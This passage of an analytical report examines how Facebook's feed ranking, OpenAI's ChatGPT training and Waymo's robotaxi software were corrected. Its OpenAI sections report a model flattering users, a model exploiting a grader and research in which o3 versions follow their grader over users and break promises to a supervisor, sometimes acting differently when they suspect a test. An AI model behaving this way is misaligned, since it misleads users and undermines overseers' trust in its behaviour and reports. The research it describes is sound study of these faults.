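Because the change was limited to political and health posts, software had to recognise those posts, and in many countries at risk of violence it often failed to. Like demotion, a goal change limited in this way misses any post the software fails to recognise.

In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects such as politics outweighed the benefits. Hagey and Horwitz note that the announcement came nearly a year and a half after Zuckerberg had turned down a similar change.

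### Who could change the goal

Zuckerberg's condition was flawed because a change could lower MSI even if it made users happier. In the example of the puppy and the politician, moving the article down replaces a post worth 1.55 points at the top of the feed with one worth 1.20, so MSI would fall. Staff were arguing that the score gave too much credit to angry exchanges, and almost any correction that reduced those exchanges would also reduce MSI. Users' own ratings of their feeds would have been a fairer test. Facebook already collected them, and Lada and colleagues describe surveys as its way of measuring long-term value.

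Facebook acted faster when the damage showed up in its usage figures. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that the emphasis on MSI was reducing the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones in India. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. The proposal to reduce the weight on anger took 14 months to succeed. Part of the difference may be that a drop in users is easier to measure than harm to political debate, but executives were also already watching for one.

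The integrity staff could propose new weights, but other people had to agree. According to an internal Facebook memo, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the algorithms. When the company was deciding in July 2020 whether to count anger as 0 or 0.5, employees also asked communications staff which was more "externally defendable".

There are good reasons not to let researchers change a goal on their own. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, argued in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that some proposed fixes do more harm to other aims than they are worth. A team whose job is to find harmful posts may not see what users would lose. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a May 2018 presentation in which an employee reported that people immediately used Facebook less wherever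 the company turned ranking off. A better goal can also have side effects. When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, users saw less anger and hostility but may also have seen more posts that agreed with them.

These reasons justify testing a new goal before adopting it, but not keeping the old one for another year. Facebook routinely tested changes on a small share of its users, and a trial in 2019 could probably have shown that removing the weight on anger would not reduce activity.

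Executives may also control whether anyone looks for harm. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that, according to court documents unsealed in October 2026, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that a jury found a month earlier that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, including about hate speech and misinformation. Neither report mentions the ranking weights. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta paid $17 billion to settle a case US states had brought over teenagers' addiction to social media, before Zuckerberg could testify as scheduled.

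## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins, 2025 to 2026

Facebook could change how its feed ranked posts by changing the weights in a formula. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, also weights several measures of a good result, but it uses them to train its models. A habit that a model picks up in training remains even if OpenAI later changes how it weights those measures.

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. OpenAI then trains it on examples of good answers written by people or other models, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Next, in *reinforcement learning*, the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A model can score well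 by doing something nobody intended, like the delivery driver who scans a parcel and keeps it. OpenAI has described two cases of this in some detail, one serious and one comic.

### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Instead, the model flattered people, and according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The design intent is unusually clear because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages such *sycophancy*.

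The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of users and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

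OpenAI tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. An example with invented figures shows how changes can pass separately and fail together. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The score for each reply is

score = (1 − *w*) × primary signal + *w* × user approval

where *w* is the total weight on signals of user approval.

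| Reply | Primary signal | User approval | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once *w*, the weight on approval, passes one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to that weight, either would pass a test on its own, but together they train the model to flatter.

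OpenAI has not published its real weights, and its two accounts differ in emphasis. In the first, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the later, fuller account, it presented the thumbs signal as one example among several changes and added that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. So the thumbs signal probably contributed, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery it caused.

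### Why the tests passed

OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. Its *offline evaluations*, which score a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

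The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. Flattery also pleases people immediately, while a bad decision that it encourages may take weeks to go wrong.

Only the expert testers, who chat at length with each model before release, noticed a problem. Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update. A week later, it called that the wrong decision.

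The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a company that held back every update that made a few testers uneasy would rarely release anything. But the testers' unease was a good reason to delay until someone had found the cause. Testing the model with a few dozen prompts about bad plans would probably have been enough to find it.

### Instructions, rollback and new release rules

OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday they started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

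The new instructions were an output fix, since they told the model to behave differently without removing what it had learned. The rollback went further by taking the flattering model out of use, but it left the training process unchanged, so another update could have produced the same fault. To prevent that, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a goal change, though a difficult one, because satisfaction over months is much harder to measure than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

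OpenAI also changed its rules for releasing models. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected little change.

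As part of the correction, OpenAI changed an assumption about how people used ChatGPT. It wrote that people had come to use it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. An agreeable tone does little harm in a conversation about recipes but can be dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication.

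### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The model was using the creatures in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming, and OpenAI investigated no further until GPT-5.4, when users and staff noticed a much bigger one.

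The second investigation found that the goblins were concentrated in one place. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

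times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

Instructions to be playful could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding tool, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It gave higher scores to responses with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets, though this figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

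The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without them. OpenAI tracked the words during training both with and without those instructions. The rate was much lower without them, but the two rates rose in nearly the same proportion, so if one tripled, the other roughly tripled too. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy conversations to others. A second reward signal that favoured creatures in ordinary conversations could produce the same pattern, but OpenAI's comparison found only one reward signal that stood out. Training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would be a stronger test.

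### Why the goblins outlived the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. But they appeared more often in answers from GPT-5.5, which never had the option, than in GPT-5.4's, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison.

The likely reason is that OpenAI reuses its models' output as training material. The Nerdy reward favoured playful responses, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of those responses then went into the examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on such examples uses the words more readily even before any reward is applied. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

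Retiring the personality removed the instructions that brought out the habit most strongly, but it did not change what the models had already learned or the data that would be used to train the next one. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. This kind of drift builds up from one model to the next, unlike the drift that can occur within a single long task.

### An instruction or new training

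OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Retraining would have taken too long, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning them. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data, but these two changes could only help future models.

The instruction is an output fix and is easy to reverse. For users who miss the goblins, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about them. Such an instruction works immediately and takes very little effort, but the model has to receive it every time, and it covers only the product that includes it. If the instruction lists particular words, the model may also express the same underlying style in other words.

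Removing the reward is a goal change, because the model no longer earns a higher score for mentioning creatures. Filtering the data is closer to a model update. GPT-5.5 shows why OpenAI needed both. New models would still have learned the habit from the old examples if OpenAI had removed only the reward, and a reward left in place could have brought the habit back even after filtering. The filter needs some care, since a crude one would also have removed legitimate mentions of frogs.

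OpenAI's April 2026 report gives no figures for a model trained after both corrections, so it doesn't establish how well they worked. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes another odd habit of speech, with users noticing that the chatbot had begun to swear more.

The AI company Reflection reported a similar transfer in its model Beam, which it trained on tasks that required asking a simulated customer for missing information. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. Reflection added two automatic graders to the reward for helpfulness. One lowered the score for padding, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other lowered it for holding back an answer, for instance by asking for clarification instead. The questions became less frequent, although Reflection does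 not say by how much.

A new reward can also create new problems. Reflection also wanted Beam to acknowledge gaps in its factual knowledge, and at first used a five-level score that distinguished confident answers from hedged ones. The model learned to exploit how the grader inferred confidence from an answer's wording. Reflection switched to three levels, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this system, answering scores higher on average than declining only if the model has a better than even chance of being right.

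### How a rewarded habit spreads

A little algebra helps to explain why reinforcement learning picks up habits that nobody asked for. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's responses have some trait, such as a goblin. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is the average reward for responses with the trait and *R*<sub>0</sub> the average for those without it, then

expected reward = *p* × *R*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *R*<sub>0</sub>

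Raising *p* by a small amount changes the expected reward by *R*<sub>1</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub> times that amount. Training therefore tends to make the trait more common when *R*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *R*<sub>0</sub>, even if the trait isn't what made those responses better. If the funniest answers happen to contain goblins, a reward for humour will also favour goblins.

The starting value of *p* also matters, because training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never produces. Reflection's model Beam at first hardly ever declined to answer a question, so before reinforcement learning could help, the company had to fine-tune it on examples in which the model declined two thirds of the time. OpenAI seems to have done the same for goblins by accident, since the examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would have raised the starting value of *p*.

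*Physics of RL* uses this formula in a simplified mathematical model of a more worrying trait, *reward-seeking*, in which an AI works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. This could help with almost any task, whereas skill at one kind of puzzle may help only with that kind. In the mathematical model, training on a wider variety of tasks therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to outcompete ordinary skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety this takes. These results assume that reward-seeking earns more reward at the start than ordinary skills do and carries over to new tasks at least as well, which may not be true of real systems.

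In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations set out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against measurements from several models and training set-ups. It also predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. If developers can measure these pressures during training, they may be able to find a reward like the Nerdy one before it shapes several generations of models.

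Predicting where a trait will turn up next is harder. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training programmes, then observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents generalised. This may be why a reward meant to encourage playfulness had its most visible effect on a few memorable words, but nobody has tested that explanation in the goblin case.

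### Models that follow their grader

A model can develop a habit like the goblins by repeating what has scored well, without any concept of reward. A model that deliberately seeks reward is harder to detect, because it behaves exactly as its developers want as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while users preferred single ones, and in another set the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared the code that the two copies wrote. The measure of reward-seeking was the difference

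(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A positive difference means that the model follows the grader over the users. The researchers described conflicting preferences for the two because an earlier version of the experiment, which described only one party's preference, had failed. The models had inferred that the other parties probably shared it. To check the new method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please.

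They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents put users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law in conflict, without a grader, the results changed comparatively little during training.

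Another test concerned honesty. The model could complete its task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. The 9 percent figure suggests that the model mostly kept its promise once it believed that honesty would score well. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

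OpenAI did not release these versions of o3, and later safety training could have reduced the effect. The researchers also could not rule out that something else about the documents favoured the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is a reason to doubt that all reinforcement learning makes models seek reward, though a single course project can't overturn the o3 result.

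### What a word count can miss

OpenAI could trace the rise in goblins because the word "goblin" is easy to count. Suppose that 1 answer in 10,000 contained it before GPT-5.1. A rise of 175 percent would take that to 2.75 in 10,000. Someone who read 500 answers a day would then see the word about once a week instead of once every three weeks, and might well think nothing of it. But a search through a million answers would find it in 275 instead of 100, a larger increase than chance could plausibly explain. The same search works on training data and on the responses that a reward signal favours, so OpenAI could look for the word at each stage.

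Flattery, unlike the goblins, can't be found by searching for a keyword. Whether "Great idea" is flattery or a fair judgment depends on the idea, so someone has to assess the idea to tell. An automatic grader can do this on a large scale, but one trained on people's ratings may favor agreeable answers, as people do. The goblin case shows that a reward can affect conversations it was never applied to, and that training on old outputs can pass a habit on to new models, but it can't show how often this happens with traits that nobody knows how to search for.

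Reward-seeking may be even harder to find, because a model can behave differently when it suspects a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, and wrote the code the user wanted. They chose their examples selectively, so this doesn't show how often it happens. They also cite work by Anthropic, another AI company, which monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

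Nearly everything known about ChatGPT's two episodes comes from OpenAI, which has the training data and the reward signals and chooses what to publish. Its account of the flattery is credible partly because it includes an embarrassing admission, that OpenAI overruled its own testers. The goblins were less embarrassing to discuss. OpenAI did not release the data that would let an outsider check the cause of either episode, and it gave percentages for goblin mentions without the underlying counts.

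Reflection relied on repeated human ratings to deal with faults that nobody can count. Every two weeks, it collected new ratings of its latest model's answers to 200 to 300 prompts. Five people judged each pair of answers on qualities such as correctness, focus and tone. Raters at first cared most about whether an answer covered everything, but as the model improved they gave more weight to whether it kept to the point. An automatic grader fitted to the early ratings would have kept rewarding length, so Reflection regularly readjusted its graders to match the new ratings. Such ratings might have caught GPT-4o's flattery if the raters had known to mark it down, but people who judge a single answer cannot see what happens to a user who follows its advice.

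## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

People outside the company can film a driverless taxi's mistakes because they happen on public roads, whereas most of the evidence about ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins is inside OpenAI.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Sensors and software do all the driving within a set area, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn.

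When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped, since children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form manufacturers use to notify the agency of a safety defect. Its cars had an older rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The rule is reasonable, because a robotaxi stopped in front of a bus that is trying to leave should move out of the way.

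To apply the rule about priority vehicles, the software has to predict what the other vehicle is about to do. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how it made these predictions. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate while it waited that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way, because that rule took precedence over the reason for waiting.

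According to Waymo, the older rule had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The new predictions were arguably faulty, since a bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave, but they would have done no harm if waiting for the bus had taken priority. The existing order of the rules had not caused trouble while the predictions rarely brought them into conflict. Testing the predictions or the rules alone could easily have missed the problem, so finding it before release would have required a hazard analysis of how they interact.

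### Who noticed

The earliest event that Waymo traced to this defect took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then went on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo detected this through its own fleet monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. In October, Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses, found the cause and developed a correction. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release it as a *hotfix*, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

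Also on 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, and then drove around its front and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports about this one incident. The agency thought there had probably been others, given how many miles the cars drove. The recall report does not mention the Atlanta incident, which may have had a different cause. According to the news site EVMagz, Waymo attributed the incident to the bus partially blocking the way.

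The most systematic evidence came from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, which put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). According to Hoodline's *Austin schools blast Waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025), the district first contacted Waymo in late October, when the cameras had recorded a dozen violations by its vehicles. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

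Waymo's engineers found the cause in the same month that NHTSA and the school district contacted the company, and it is unclear how far outside pressure prompted their analysis. But the bus cameras had an advantage over Waymo's monitoring because they did not depend on the cars' software. If a car's software misclassifies a bus's signals as off, the car's own records may show nothing wrong when it drives past, while the bus camera's footage still shows the stop arm.

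### Violations after the update

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the school district about its software updates. The district's lawyers understood this to mean that the updates were already in place. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, they pointed out that five of the 19 violations had happened since 5 November. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

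That conclusion was premature. Waymo began installing the hotfix on 5 November, and the last of the 19 violations came three days before the installation was finished, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. But Waymo could have avoided the confusion by telling the district when every car would have the update.

Waymo had updated every affected car by 1 December. That day, one of its cars still passed a bus that was loading students and had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

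Early that month, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a joint test. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. A short test can easily miss a fault that occurs only occasionally. Suppose that a car wrongly passes one bus in every 100 it meets, and that the test includes 50 encounters. The chance of seeing no violation is then

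0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61

so the test would miss the fault more often than not. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that may have confused the cars on the road. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

### The request to stop driving at school hours

In its November letter, the district had demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. This would have been an output fix, because it would have kept the cars away from most school buses without changing the software. It would also have taken them off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours.

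Waymo refused to pause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. If so, a pause might have made the streets less safe, since some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. But this argument assumed that the update worked, which the violation of 1 December gave reason to doubt.

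Four days after the district's letter, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would stop operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them and had already updated them, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. It was useful because it put the defect, the supposed cause and the remedy on the public record, where NHTSA could later check them against what the cars did.

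Waymo has been more willing to restrict its service in other cases. In June 2026 it recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive into construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026), and it limited freeway driving while it worked on a fix. In November it suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets after two incidents prompted California regulators to step in (Weaver, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*, 2026). Freeways may be easier to give up, because a taxi can often take another road. Waymo could perhaps have made a similar compromise in Austin by keeping its cars off streets with school bus stops when the buses were running.

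### A wrong answer from Michigan

A human mistake caused one of the violations after the update, or was at least the final step in it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, describes the violation in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026).

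At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

While the Waymo car waited, it sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to *remote assistance*, a service in which people at a distance give a car information or advice without driving it. Another car passed the bus, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

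The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant got this wrong. Its report does not cover what the assistant could see, how much time there was to answer, or how many other cars the assistant was handling. Experiments on people who supervise automation suggest that any of these could matter. The report also does not explain why the car needed to ask.

Waymo uses remote assistance to make its cars safer and to get them moving again when the software can't resolve a situation. Here the car was already correctly waiting for the school bus, and a wrong "no" from remote assistance sent it past while the bus was loading children. A wrong "yes" would have been much less serious, because it would only have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left.

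A safer design might let an assistant's "yes" keep the car in place but require more than a single "no" to release it, such as a "no" from a second person. If each assistant wrongly answers "no" once in 100 times, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 times. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture will tend to make the same mistake. Waymo could also have the car wait whenever its own cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant says.

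### What the new priority could not fix

According to the recall report, the hotfix stopped the software from putting the rule about priority vehicles above the duty to wait for a school bus with active signals. This was a goal change, because it altered the priority of the system's rules. In simplified form:

| Software's reading of the scene | Before the hotfix | After the hotfix |
|---|---|---|
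| Signals on, car not in the way | Waits | Waits |
| Signals on, car in the way | Drives on | Waits |
| Signals off | Drives on | Drives on |

Waymo could instead have corrected the predictions with a model update. Changing the priority was probably the better choice, because the car will now wait even if a future release again makes it wrongly predict that it is in the way. The main drawback is that a car may sometimes wait when it really is blocking a bus or an ambulance.

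But the new priority helps only if the software recognises that the signals are on. On 12 January, because of the assistant's answer, it did not (the bottom row of the table), so the hotfix made no difference. Correcting that would require changing an assumption, since Waymo's designers evidently assumed that an assistant's answer was reliable enough to act on.

The hotfix also could not help with cars that never stopped. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars treated school buses like stop signs, and that some did not stop at all. The release included other improvements to the cars' behavior around school buses, but the recall report doesn't describe them.

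Some of the earlier violations do not fit Waymo's explanation either. Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November. The school district had recorded 19 violations by then, so even if all 12 citations came from Austin, at least seven violations are unexplained. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dates the violations back to the first week of classes in August, weeks before most cars had the new release. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. Waymo seems to have had at least one other problem with school buses before August, and a correction aimed at the August release may not have fixed it.

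### Testing the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three quarters of Waymo's own fleet, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the hotfix (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The agency will examine what caused these later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. It could then press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

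A majority sounds damning, but it says little without the dates and the total. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Between the start of the Austin school year and the end of the rollout there were about 13 weeks. Between then and the recall query there were roughly 35 weeks of classes. If incidents had continued at exactly the same weekly rate, the share after the hotfix would have been

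35 / (13 + 35) ≈ 73 percent

so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen. But if NHTSA's count stops in mid-January, it includes only about six weeks of classes after the hotfix. An unchanged rate would then have put just 32 percent of the incidents after it, and a majority would mean that the problem had got worse.

Austin's school district recorded 19 violations before Waymo completed the rollout and five more by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* adds one on 25 March. These figures don't show a majority after the rollout, so NHTSA must be counting incidents from other places, or incidents that did not lead to a ticket. NHTSA had asked Waymo for both in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also defined incidents broadly, including passing a bus whose stop arm was only starting to extend.

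Violations in Austin fell from about 1.5 a week before the hotfix to a little under one a week in the six weeks of classes after it. With so few violations, chance could explain the difference.

In its reply to the recall query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. If the original rate in Austin had continued, the district's cameras would have caught about 30 more violations in the roughly 20 weeks of classes between April and early November. Zero citations would therefore be strong evidence of improvement there, if Waymo's statement is correct and its cars still encountered as many buses. It is weaker evidence about other cities, because a car that passes a bus without a camera usually won't get a ticket.

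Even a real improvement would not show that the November hotfix worked, because Waymo may have made later changes that did more, and it has not said which ones it means. The causes of most of the later incidents are also unknown. The 12 January case involved a remote assistant, but nobody has published how many of the others did. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (Koopman), the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

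### Compared with human drivers

Human drivers illegally pass school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do because there are far more human drivers. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district started using them. That is roughly 195 a week over a school year of about 36 weeks. Waymo's cars committed 1.5 a week, or about one in 130 violations.

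Waymo's cars were worse than the average driver if they made up fewer than one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. That seems likely, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars across all its cities, although a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, the figure needed for this comparison. The recall report says that Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped buses, but it gives no numbers.

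Waymo's overall crash record looks better than its record with school buses. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites the company's figure of 92 percent fewer accidents involving pedestrians. The Texas Tribune (2026) found fewer than two dozen collisions involving self-driving cars in Austin in 2024, in a county that had 15,872 crashes. No one has reported a Waymo car hitting a child while passing a school bus. But in January 2026 one struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, described in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (NHTSA, 2026).

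Waymo argued in the recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while they passed a bus. That probably made the violations less dangerous than the same manoeuvre by a distracted driver. But the absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because Austin and Atlanta had counted only 33 violations between them by January. If one pass in 11 led to a collision, there would still be about a 4 percent chance of seeing none in 33. The real risk is surely much lower than one in 11, but 33 cases are too few to show how much lower.

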